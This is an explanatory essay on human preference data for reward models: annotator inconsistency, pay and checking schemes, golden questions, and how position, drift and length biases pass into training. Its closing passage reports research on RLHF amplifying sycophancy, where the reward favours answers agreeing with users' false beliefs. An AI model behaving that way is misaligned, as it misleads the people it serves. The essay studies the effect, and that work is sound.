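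The PluriHarms rate has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other. One of these four pairs asks for two descriptions of cruelty to a cat, one much more graphic. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the annotator agreed with the researchers and scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

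The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers judged that they differed only in wording. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of the 281 pairs of ratings, but more than 30 points apart in 17%.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
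| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |

One annotator gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. The average also fell by 15 points, which suggests a framing effect. But the prompts may not be quite equivalent. The first mentions ignoring alarms, while the second is a request for a plan to maximise power output, which could sound more like ordinary engineering to someone who knows little about reactors.

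On the app prompts, nearly as many people gave very different scores, but the averages were almost the same, so the changes mostly cancelled out. That looks more like noise than a framing effect. It would help to know how often people change their score by 30 points when they see the same prompt twice, but nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey on wording with 15 participants and report that about 13% of them, or two people, were inconsistent.

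### The 44 repeated answers

In PRISM, some people rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 pairs of these ratings that differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude, since it is hard to see what preference could produce those scores. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A third person gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that just repeated the question, and had probably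 not read it properly the first time.

These examples show that large contradictions happen, but not how often. The researchers selected the 44 pairs because their scores were far apart, and they don't report how many repeated answers received similar scores. The pairs also aren't all independent, since three ratings of one greeting can make three pairs.

The classification also relied on the researchers' judgement. They decided that nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They cite the link between content and category as evidence for their taxonomy, but they had chosen the category partly by looking at the content. Someone might equally have a stable view that the greeting is fine but not know what number to give it.

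Context could also explain some of the changes. The researchers matched the prompt, the answer and the model, but not the earlier conversation or any other answers on the screen. In one of their examples, a model agrees to change the subject during a discussion of slavery, which might be tactful at one point and evasive at another. Similarly, a person who rates several greetings together may score a plain one lower next to a warmer one than next to a rude one. If that happened in PRISM, a person's scores could change even if their preferences stayed the same.

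Selecting cases for disagreement can make annotators' opinions look less stable than they are. In the Estonian study, Gailit and colleagues chose 250 texts for a second round of ratings, 220 of them because one annotator's score had been more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. When two of the annotators rated these texts again four months later, their new scores had correlations of only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier ones.

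But the two annotators' new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, although they had barely agreed on these texts the first time. They could hardly have agreed so well by answering at random. More likely, many of the original scores were unusual for the people who gave them, and selecting the largest disagreements picked those scores out. The second time, most scores were closer to what each annotator would usually give. The same may be true of many of the 44 pairs in PRISM.

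### Would removing inconsistent annotators help?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. If inconsistent people are more lenient, adding more annotators won't cancel out their mistakes.

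However, the measure of inconsistency here is different from the one above. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

inconsistency = variance of ratings within the theme / variance expected for a random set of the same person's ratings

A low value means that someone gives similar ratings to everything in a theme, which isn't the same as being consistent. Suppose one annotator gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm, while another gives 90 to requests for methods and 20 to requests for help. The first will usually look more consistent, even though the second may be more careful. Some people may have low values because they treat a whole subject as harmful, and they could be expected to give higher ratings.

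The 18.6% is also hard to reconcile with the details. For each prompt, the researchers simulated a majority vote among five randomly drawn annotators. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the 18.6% comes from adding these counts, there were about 150 prompts, and removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of the verdicts.

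Even that figure needs a baseline, because removing half of the annotators at random would also change some verdicts, especially on prompts where opinion was evenly divided. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Four explanations for a changed answer

When an annotator picks one answer today and the other tomorrow, she may have been careless. She may have a stable preference but express it with some noise, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. She may have formed a new preference each time, or she may have no preference at all.

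A high rate of contradictions is not enough to rule out a stable preference. Suppose that an annotator chooses answer A with probability p each time she sees a pair, regardless of what she chose before. The chance that she makes the same choice twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

If the Bradley–Terry model describes her and A leads by one point, p is 0.73 and she repeats her choice only 61% of the time. This rises to 79% with a two-point lead and 91% with a three-point lead. If the answers are equally good, she repeats her choice 50% of the time, just like someone with no preference, even though she may have read both answers carefully and correctly judged them equal.

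It therefore helps to include some pairs where one answer is clearly better. A careful annotator with a noisy preference should almost always get these right. Someone who picks at random 10% of the time will get about 5% of them wrong, however large the difference in quality. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness can't explain all inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items. This is a reasonable argument against constant carelessness, but someone can pass every check and still lose concentration later.

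To detect a constructed preference, researchers need to show annotators the same pair of answers in different contexts. Suppose an annotator picks the more accurate answer 90% of the time when she has just been thinking about accuracy, but only 10% of the time when she has been thinking about kindness. If she judged the pair twice in the same context, she would repeat her choice 82% of the time. If the context changed in between, she would repeat it only 18% of the time. A researcher who collected equal numbers of both kinds of repeat, without recording the context, would find that she repeated her choice half the time, and might conclude that she had no preference.

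The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Close pair repeated in the same context | Pair with a clear winner | Same pair in a different context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often changes | Some mistakes | Little further change |
| Noise around a stable preference | Often changes | Few mistakes | Little further change |
| Constructed preference | Usually stays the same | Few mistakes, unless the context changes what counts as better | Changes in a predictable direction |
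| No preference | Changes about half the time | Many mistakes | No reliable pattern, unless the person falls back on a habit |

Habits make the last row harder to interpret. Someone who has no preference and always picks the answer on the right will seem perfectly consistent until the answers change sides. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of language models in ten Indian languages, checked for this by repeating 10% of the pairs with the responses swapped. Each model also appeared equally often in both positions. Such a check can reveal one person's habits only if the same person judges both versions. If different people judge them, ordinary disagreement gets mixed in with the effect of position.

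Annotators could also say when they have no preference, but only if the task lets them. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences. This may have worked, since the averaged judgements favoured one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

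Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since three people choosing at random between two options will all agree a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues also averaged only the three most similar judgements, which makes agreement more likely. Their measure of agreement, weighted kappa, rose from 0.49 in the raw data to 0.88 after they dropped outlying judgements, pairs with widely spread opinions and pairs with no clear winner. The cleaned data may well be better for training a reward model, but kappa rose largely because they removed disagreements, so 0.49 is the better guide to how far the annotators agreed.

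## How does annotators' pay differ from the stakes in a laboratory?

Some of the disagreement between annotators may come from carelessness, and how careful people are depends partly on what they are paid for. On a price list, participants' choices determine what they receive, whereas annotators earn the same whichever answer they prefer.

"Higher stakes" therefore means something different in the two settings. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 20, they also multiplied the difference in payoff between a good choice and a bad one. Paying an annotator 20 times as much creates no such difference, because the pay is still the same whichever answer they pick. The extra money may attract better-qualified people or make them keener to keep the job, but it gives them no reason to pick one answer over the other. Whether their pay depends on how well they do the work matters more for the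 data than how much they are paid.

### Four ways to pay for a comparison

Companies can pay annotators in several ways and often combine them.

| Scheme | How to earn more | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | Work longer | Leaves time to read, but doesn't reward reading |
| Piece rate | Finish more comparisons | Makes care expensive |
| Bonus for passing checks | Give the answer the checker expects | Rewards care only where the check can detect it |
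| Risk of rejected work or removal | Stay above the reviewer's standard | Strong if the job is worth keeping and the standard is clear |

Hourly pay seems to be the most common, at least in job advertisements. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted nearly 4,000 open roles with a stated hourly rate. The next day, the same job board's home page, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, listed about 5,000 open roles of all kinds. The median advertised rate was $50 an hour, and most fell between $35 and $150. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, advertised rates ranged from $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest-paying.

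Some specialists can earn more. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October. The title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a higher figure. Besides comparing answers, some of these experts write scoring guides, which developers use to train models and evaluate the models' answers.

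Average earnings look more modest. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or less than three hours' pay at the median advertised rate. Still, an annotator on $50 an hour would take four and a half hours to earn $225, the average that people took home from Holt and Laury's 90× sessions. Annotators may earn as much as well-paid laboratory participants, but their pay doesn't depend on which answer they prefer.

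The working conditions are less attractive than the rates. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature by Josh Dzieza, describes the experience of a writer who uses the pseudonym Katya. Mercor required her to agree to a background check and install monitoring software before she could start. Her first project was to write questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and detailed criteria for an ideal answer. Managers never told her whose model it was. They paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. On her next project, she rated chatbot conversations for how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable.

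Mercor once dismissed thousands of data labellers and rehired them for a similar project at considerably lower pay, according to Futurism. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training, time spent waiting for work, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among the problems of US data workers. A union has an interest in highlighting bad conditions, but unclear metrics would also harm the data, since people can't work towards a standard they don't know.

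### What a careless answer costs

Suppose a risk-neutral participant isn't paying attention and ticks the safe option in row 7 of Holt and Laury's list. In that row, the safe option pays $1.88 on average and the risky one $2.725, so the mistake costs her an average of 84.5 cents if the row is drawn for payment. The chance of that is one in ten, so her expected loss is about 8 cents, or $1.69 with prizes 20 times as large. If she filled in the whole sheet at random, she would lose an average of 44 cents with the original prizes and $8.73 with the larger ones.

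The mistake costs a cautious person even less. If her r is 0.5, the safe option in row 7 is worth as much to her as a certain $1.88 and the risky one as much as a certain $2.16, a difference of only 28 cents before allowing for the draw.

These sums are small, but the incentive works without a supervisor because a careless participant can expect to lose money even if nobody else knows what she prefers.

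An annotator's financial incentive to work carefully depends on somebody checking her work. In an invented example, an annotator earns $4 per comparison and needs five minutes to compare two answers carefully, but only one minute to glance at them. Careful work brings in $48 an hour, close to the median advertised rate, while glancing brings in $240. If an hour of her time is worth $48, the four extra minutes cost her $3.20 per comparison, and without checks they earn her no extra pay.

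Now suppose that the company checks one comparison in 20, and that a careful answer passes 95% of the time and a careless one 55%. On any given comparison, care reduces the chance of failing a check by

(1/20) × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.02

To make up for the $3.20, the difference between passing and failing a check must be worth at least

$3.20 / 0.02 = $160

A bonus of $160 equals the pay for 40 comparisons. Paying it for each passed check would add nearly $8 to the cost of every comparison, about twice the base pay. Companies therefore have a good reason to rely on the threat of removing annotators, which costs them much less.

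The threat of removal is stronger the longer annotators expect the job to last. If the job pays an annotator $20 an hour more than her next best option and she works 20 hours a week, removal costs her $400 for every week the project would have continued. She would lose $4,000 if the project had ten weeks left, but only $160 if it had two days left in a five-day week. A company that cancels projects without warning therefore gives its annotators less reason to try to keep their jobs.

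An annotator on an hourly wage loses no money by reading carefully, though it takes effort. But she can also spend the paid time doing something else. Time-tracking software shows how long she had a comparison open, which is weak evidence that she read it.

### When the check is an expert's opinion

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how many checks a company needs to tell whether an annotator is careful. In their model, she considers a comparison properly with probability η and otherwise picks at random. When she is careful, she prefers the first answer with probability p. An expert who judges the same pair prefers it with probability p_e. They agree with probability

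P(agree) = 1/2 + 2η · (p − 1/2) · (p_e − 1/2)

If a fully careful annotator and the expert each independently prefer the first answer 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of comparisons. If each prefers it only 70% of the time, they agree on 58%, barely more than the 50% she would get by guessing.

Suppose the company wants to distinguish a fully careful annotator from one who is careful 80% of the time. It accepts a 5% risk of passing the less careful one and a 20% risk of failing the careful one. By the formula, it needs about 120 checks on the clear pairs, but about 5,900 on the close ones.

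Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the lowest error rate that any test could achieve on four real preference datasets. On three of them, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 inspected comparisons per annotator. On the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner, it would need far fewer. If an annotator does 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them. A company that could afford this might as well hire the experts to do the labelling, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

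The formula also implies that an honest annotator can do worse than chance if her taste differs from the expert's. Suppose that on some type of question the expert prefers the formal answer 70% of the time and the annotator prefers it only 30% of the time. If she is fully careful, they agree on 42% of comparisons. Flipping a coin would raise that to 50%, and always choosing the formal answer would raise it to 70%.

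Even an annotator who shares the expert's taste can match the expert more often by not reporting her own preferences. Her honest answers agree with the expert's 58% of the time, but always choosing the expert's favourite raises that to 70%. A bonus for agreement therefore pays people to predict the checker's view, or the majority's if the bonus is for agreeing with other annotators.

Sometimes the company wants annotators to predict an expert's verdict, for example when the expert is a doctor and one of the answers recommends a dangerous dose. But if the company wants to know what a range of people prefer, it may pay hundreds of annotators and mostly learn what they think one expert would say.

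### Asking the same person twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose comparing annotators with themselves instead. The company slips some comparisons into the work twice and counts how often the annotator gives the same answer. An honest annotator with unusual taste passes this check. If δ measures how unstable a careful person's answers are, the probability of a match is

P(same answer) = 1/2 + η · (1 − δ) / 2

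In their simulations of bonus schemes, δ is usually 0.02. A fully careful annotator then repeats her choice 99% of the time, and one who is careful 80% of the time repeats it 89% of the time. About 40 repeated comparisons are enough to tell the two annotators apart with roughly the same error rates as before, however close the options in each pair are. The method also avoids the cost of paying an expert.

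The advantage depends heavily on δ being small. In the model, disagreement comes from differences between people, and each person has a nearly fixed opinion about each pair. But a careful annotator who is torn, and would choose the first answer 70% of the time, repeats her choice only 58% of the time when she sees the pair again. That corresponds to a δ of 0.84, at which the check is no better than asking an expert with the same taste. The repeated ratings described earlier suggest that people are often torn, so a δ of 0.02 looks optimistic for close comparisons. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried larger values of δ, and their method still beat expert checks over a wide range of sample sizes.

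The other weak point is the assumption that careless people choose at random. Somebody who always picks the longer answer will repeat almost every choice without reading the answers. Paying a bonus for consistency gives people a reason to adopt a rule like this.

### A pass mark or a sliding scale

A company also has to decide how the results of its checks affect pay. With a pass mark, an annotator earns a bonus on top of her base pay if she passes enough checks. On a sliding scale, each check she passes adds the same amount to her pay.

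Liu, Wang and colleagues compare both schemes with an ideal one in which the company can see exactly how careful the annotator is. In reality, luck affects the checks, which makes her pay uncertain. People who dislike risk want compensation for this, so the company does worse than in the ideal case. As the number of checks n grows, its loss shrinks in proportion to

- 1 / √(n · log n) with a pass mark
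- 1 / n with a sliding scale

If these rates held exactly, going from 100 checks to 10,000 would make the loss about 14 times smaller with a pass mark and 100 times smaller with a sliding scale. The loss falls more slowly with a pass mark because more checks measure an annotator's work more precisely, which lets her save some effort by aiming closer to the mark. Because she aims closer, she still runs some risk of missing the bonus.

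The rates apply when the number of checks is large, so they don't show which scheme is better with 20 checks. They also depend on annotators disliking risk, the trait that Holt and Laury's list measures. If r is 0, annotators don't mind an uncertain bonus, and a steep enough sliding scale matches the ideal with any number of checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their results in simulations with assumed costs of effort, not on paid annotators.

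### Golden questions

A golden question is an item with a known answer, mixed into the work to check the annotator. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good one has an answer that hardly anyone would dispute and looks like the rest of the work. They select the comparisons for which an existing reward model gives its most confident predictions, and suggest that experts then review the selection. On most of the six datasets they tried, the predictions in the most confident tenth matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time.

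In a test of the method, 90 people recruited through Prolific each made nine comparisons, choosing the safer of two answers. Two of the nine were golden questions, and people who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. Half of the participants saw golden questions that looked like all the others. The rest saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response.

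The table shows how accurate people were on the other seven comparisons.

| Type of golden question | Got both right | Got at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed did better work, whichever type of golden question they had. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that realistic golden questions identify good annotators better. That is plausible, but with 45 people per group and seven comparisons each, the 4-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of roughly 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

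Everyone was offered the same bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that it made anyone more careful. Two golden questions are also too few to deter guessing, since a person who clicks at random gets both right a quarter of the time. With ten questions, the chance of getting them all right falls to about one in a thousand. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few dozen and a hundred.

A deeper limitation is that golden questions need clear answers, so they can't test the unclear cases where human judgement is most useful. An annotator can pass every golden question and still be careless with close comparisons, and the company has no way of detecting it.

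### When an AI supplies the answer

Many annotators now start from an AI's suggestion and correct it where necessary. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that it becomes harder to pay for careful checking as the AI improves. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The annotator chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1 and catches a mistake with probability q(e). Her final answer is correct with probability

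1 − p · (1 − q(e))

An annotator who accepts every AI suggestion without checking is still right with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability that a suggestion is wrong. When the AI is right 99% of the time, perfect checking raises her accuracy by only one percentage point.

One of their examples assumes that q(e) = e and that effort costs her e²/2. If the company pays R for each correct answer, her expected gain is

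R · (1 − p · (1 − e)) − e²/2

The annotator's expected payoff is highest when her effort e equals R·p, where R is the payment and p is the probability that the AI is wrong. The company must therefore pay R = 0.8/p to get an effort of 0.8 from her. That is 4 units if the AI is wrong 20% of the time and 80 units if it is wrong 1% of the time, although the effort costs her only 0.32 units in both cases.

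Yin and colleagues show that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, including simple piece rates and bonuses for golden questions or for agreeing with other annotators, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. It might grow much more slowly under complicated rules than under simple piece rates.

Their solution is for the company to plant mistakes in a small share ρ of tasks, showing the annotator a suggestion it knows to be wrong and paying a bonus b if she corrects it. In the same example, her best effort is e = ρ·b, which no longer depends on how good the AI is. If 5% of tasks contain a planted mistake, a bonus of 16 units produces an effort of 0.8. The expected bonus per task is 0.05 × 16 × 0.8 = 0.64 units, compared with nearly 80 units for accuracy pay when the AI is wrong 1% of the time.

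The proof assumes that pay can't be negative, so the company can't fine annotators for mistakes. But losing a good job is a kind of fine, so the threat of dismissal should make the collapse less severe among well-paid annotators. It won't remove the problem, because annotators who never check a good AI's suggestions are rarely caught.

Yin and colleagues tested the full method, which also selects the most informative items to label, on a US election survey and a set of protein data. It cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 80% on the survey and 70% on the protein data. However, the annotators were simulated to behave exactly as the model assumes.

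Some evidence suggests that people slack off when an AI is good. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters used an AI to help assess applicants' maths skills from their résumés. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than those with the weaker AI, who stayed alert and improved with practice. Knowledge at Wharton, summarising research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, suggests that some organisations may sensibly prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. It also recommends AI with predictable weak spots, so that people know where to look.

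A preference comparison doesn't normally come with a suggested verdict, but annotators can get one from a chatbot. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs, Futurism reports. The company doesn't control the chatbot's suggestion, so it can't plant a mistake in it and can only look for comparisons that AI models tend to get wrong. Yin and colleagues consider selecting such comparisons a second-best option, because it changes the mix of tasks.

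This conflicts with the other advice about golden questions. If a reward model picks the questions it is most certain about, another AI will probably get them right too. These questions can catch a person who clicks at random, but an annotator who pastes every comparison into a chatbot would probably earn the bonus. To catch her, the company needs questions that have a clear answer for people but not for models, and these get harder to find as models improve.

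### What would higher pay change?

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied annotators' pay and measured how their comparisons of model outputs change. Liu, Cai and colleagues used real annotators but offered them all the same bonus, and the other two papers relied on theory and simulation. So nobody can say how many more comparisons annotators would make carefully if a company paid them $100 an hour instead of $50, or moved $10 of the wage into a bonus.

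The closest evidence comes from other tasks. In Nairobi, the very large bonus made students work longer but clearly improved their answers on only one type of problem. If annotators respond similarly, better incentives should help most where a careful reader can find an error, such as a wrong sum or an invented quotation, and less where two answers are about equally good.

Bonuses may do even less to reduce the influence of order and layout. An irrelevant number swayed the students in Nairobi just as strongly when the large bonus was at stake. A person who doesn't notice that the previous item has affected her judgement can't correct for it by trying harder.

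## Which of these effects reach the reward model?

An influence on annotators matters for training only if it changes the scores that the reward model learns. The Bradley–Terry formula offers a way to check. You add the distortion to the formula, work out how often annotators would then choose each answer, and turn that share back into a score gap as if nothing were wrong, since that is what training does. If a share p of annotators prefer answer A, then

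fitted gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

An ideal reward model would learn this gap from unlimited comparisons of one pair, but a real model fits thousands of pairs with the same parameters, so its gaps are less exact.

### A bonus for the left slot

Suppose A deserves a score 0.5 higher than B, and annotators choose as though the answer on the left had a bonus of 0.4. Then

P(A preferred, with A on the left) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.5 + 0.4)) = 71%

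P(A preferred, with A on the right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.5 − 0.4)) = 52%

If A is always on the left, the fitted gap is 0.9. If a coin toss decides the slot, A wins 62% of the time, which implies a gap of 0.48. Randomising removes the directional bias but still shrinks the fitted gap slightly, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. The left-slot bonus raises A's win rate by 8.8 percentage points when A is on the left and lowers it by 9.7 when A is on the right.

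For any true gap d and bonus b, random slots give

fitted gap = ln((e^d + cosh b) / (e^−d + cosh b)), where cosh b = (e^b + e^−b) / 2

The table shows the fitted gap when the true gap is 0.5.

| Slot bonus | A always on the favoured side | A always on the other side | Random slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2.50 | −1.50 | 0.21 |

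The effect in the first row is about as large as the imbalance in HelpSteer2, if that imbalance is entirely a slot effect. In the test by Wedgwood and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response 61% of the time, which would require a bonus of about 0.46. Human slot effects are probably nearer the top of the table. When Watts and colleagues repeated comparisons with the answers swapped, people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average, so the slot can have decided at most about a tenth of the comparisons.

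When answers are assigned to slots at random, the shrinkage at a bonus of 0.4 hardly matters. The same answer still scores higher, and shrinking every gap in score by 4% has the same effect on the language model as making the penalty for drifting from its starting point 4% stronger.

Slot effects are more of a problem when an answer's slot depends on its content. Suppose two models write equally good answers, but one model's answers appear on the left 80% of the time. If the left slot has a bonus of 0.4, annotators would choose that model's answers 56% of the time. The reward model's input doesn't include the slots, so training would link the extra wins to something in the text and produce a reward gap of 0.24 in favour of that model's style.

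Some judging models read both answers together, so they can learn a slot effect directly. Wang and colleagues trained a few of these models and tried adding a copy of each comparison to the training data with the answers swapped. This should stop the model from favouring a slot, but the annotator's own slot effect is still in the label.

If the developer has recorded the slots, the formula can include the bonus:

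log-odds of preferring A = s_A − s_B + γ when A is on the left, and s_A − s_B − γ when it is on the right

In the example, the log-odds are 0.9 and 0.1, so γ is 0.4 and the gap is exactly 0.5. Statisticians use a similar term for home advantage in sport, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits it to Davidson and Beaver (1977). But a single bonus for the left slot may be too simple. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) argues that order effects in tournament chess may be larger among stronger players. The left-slot bonus may also differ between a pair of short jokes and a pair of long legal answers.

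### Stricter, or looking for something else

Annotators may become stricter during a session. If someone rates single answers and marks everything 5 points lower by the end, the last answer will look 5 points worse than an equally good one at the start. In a comparison, both answers lose the same amount c, which cancels:

(s_A − c) − (s_B − c) = s_A − s_B

AQA, an English exam board, says the advantage of comparing essays instead of marking them is that it removes the effect of each judge's tendency to be lenient or severe. Beck and colleagues reported a decline in hate speech labels, but their data came from labels given to individual items, not from comparisons. Even if that decline is real, the same drift would mostly disappear from preference comparisons.

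A small part of the effect could still reach the reward model. Annotators for HelpSteer2 could reject both responses as invalid, and Wang and colleagues left those judgements out. A stricter annotator would reject more pairs, leaving fewer weak answers in the data.

Single ratings can also tolerate this kind of drift if the items come in random order. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of antithesis in research papers they found annoying. One applied the label to 5.6% of the 2026 items in the first batch and, on a different day, to 10.0% of those in the second. Since the order was random, a drift like this raises the rate for every group of items, so comparisons between groups are safer than the rates themselves.

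A change in what the annotator looks for doesn't cancel. Suppose she judges accuracy a and kindness k, with weights that depend on the time t:

gap at time t = w_a(t) · (a_A − a_B) + w_k(t) · (k_A − k_B)

Suppose response A is one unit more accurate than response B, and B is one unit kinder. At the start of the session, a rater gives accuracy a weight of 1 and kindness a weight of 0.5, so A scores 0.5 higher and she prefers it 62% of the time. By the end, the weights have swapped, and she prefers A only 38% of the time. If the pair is equally likely to come up at either point, A wins half the time and the fitted gap between the scores is zero. Random order averages the drift rather than removing it, so the reward model learns a mix of her early and late preferences, which is wrong if the developer wanted the judgement she made when fresh.

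Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an average over contexts can be worth learning. They consider it defensible to treat someone's choosing A in 75% of contexts as a weak preference and train on it. They object when the choice depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of presentation.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply similar reasoning to annotators under strain. They suspect that strain may lead annotators to favour emotionally validating answers. If a fraction f of judgements come from people in this state, and the state changes the probability of choosing an answer by δ, the overall probability changes by f · δ. With illustrative values of 20% for f and 15 percentage points for δ, an even pair moves from 50% to 53%, a gap of about 0.12 in log-odds. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation,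 and nobody has shown that strain changes preference comparisons.

### When the system picks the next pair

Random order at least spreads drift evenly over subjects. Some systems instead use earlier judgements to choose each new pair. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes one that updates its estimates of answer quality as judgements arrive and uses them to select the next pairs. The system matched or beat earlier methods with a sixth of the data, so developers have a good reason to choose pairs this way.

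Suppose such a system is uncertain about everyday questions first and medical questions later, and the annotator drifts from accuracy to kindness as before. The everyday pairs get a fitted gap of 0.5 in favour of the accurate answer, and the medical pairs get 0.5 in favour of the kind one. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn that kindness matters more in medicine. The labels would look the same if people really did want kinder answers to medical questions. With single ratings, the later subject would look worse even if the annotator only became stricter.

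Selecting uncertain pairs also gives the slot more influence. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties because they are the most informative. With a slot bonus of 0.4, moving an answer from right to left raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points in an exact tie, but by only 4 points if the answer is already ahead by 3 on the same scale.

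The usual reliability checks may not reveal a problem. In educational testing, where examiners compare essays, Cambridge Assessment's *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* reports simulations in which choosing pairs adaptively produced reliability figures above 0.8 from random data. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that adaptive schedules can also greatly increase the bias in the fitted scores. Those studies gave each essay its own score, whereas a reward model shares its parameters across answers, so the problem may differ in size. Even so, a high reliability figure from adaptively chosen pairs doesn't prove that the annotators agree.

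### Low effort and long answers

If higher stakes raise or lower an annotator's opinion of every answer, the change cancels like a change in strictness. They can reach the reward model by changing how much weight the annotator gives to some feature. Take length as the feature:

log-odds of preferring A = (q_A − q_B) + (β_L + β_LS · S) · (L_A − L_B)

The terms are:

- q: the quality of each answer
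- L: its length, in hundreds of words
- S: 1 if little depends on the annotator's care, and 0 if a lot does
- β_L: the weight on length when a lot depends on care
- β_LS: the extra weight on length when little does

The last term is an interaction between stakes and a feature. Fitzgerald warned that comparing averages can miss this kind of bias.

Suppose A is better by 0.5 but B is 100 words longer. Careful annotators ignore length, so β_L is 0, and low stakes add a weight of 0.6 per 100 words. With high stakes, annotators prefer A 62% of the time and the fitted gap is 0.5. With low stakes, the fitted gap is −0.1, so the reward model ranks the worse answer first. Swapping the slots doesn't change this, because the extra 100 words move with the answer, and neither does shuffling the items. If half the judgements are made with high stakes and half with low stakes, the fitted gap is 0.20.

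The 0.6 is invented because there seems to be no experiment to take it from. A confident tone would have the same effect if hurried readers rely on it. Low effort might also reduce the weight on quality, which would make the result worse.

Noise alone might have a similar effect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on public preference data after randomly swapping some of the labels. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped. Labels with half swapped at random contain no information about length, so the correlation must come from something else, perhaps what the model learned before. Wu uses different symbols for the two correlations, so they may not be the same measure.

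In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give a formal result about a feature of the answer itself, namely agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they take every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one and average the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the population's preferences, the reward favours agreement on average exactly when this number is positive. The result assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons doesn't change it.

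The average is over log-odds rather than wins, so an answer that is favoured in most pairings can still get the lower reward. Suppose there are ten equally likely pairings, and the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine of them and 2% of the time in the tenth. Its average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward slightly favours correction.

Further training can enlarge the bias. In the ideal case, a change of Δr in the reward gap multiplies the odds of producing one answer over the other by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the example with half the judgements made at low stakes, the longer answer gained about 0.3 in reward. That multiplies its odds by about 1.35 if λ is 1, and by about 20 if λ is 0.1.

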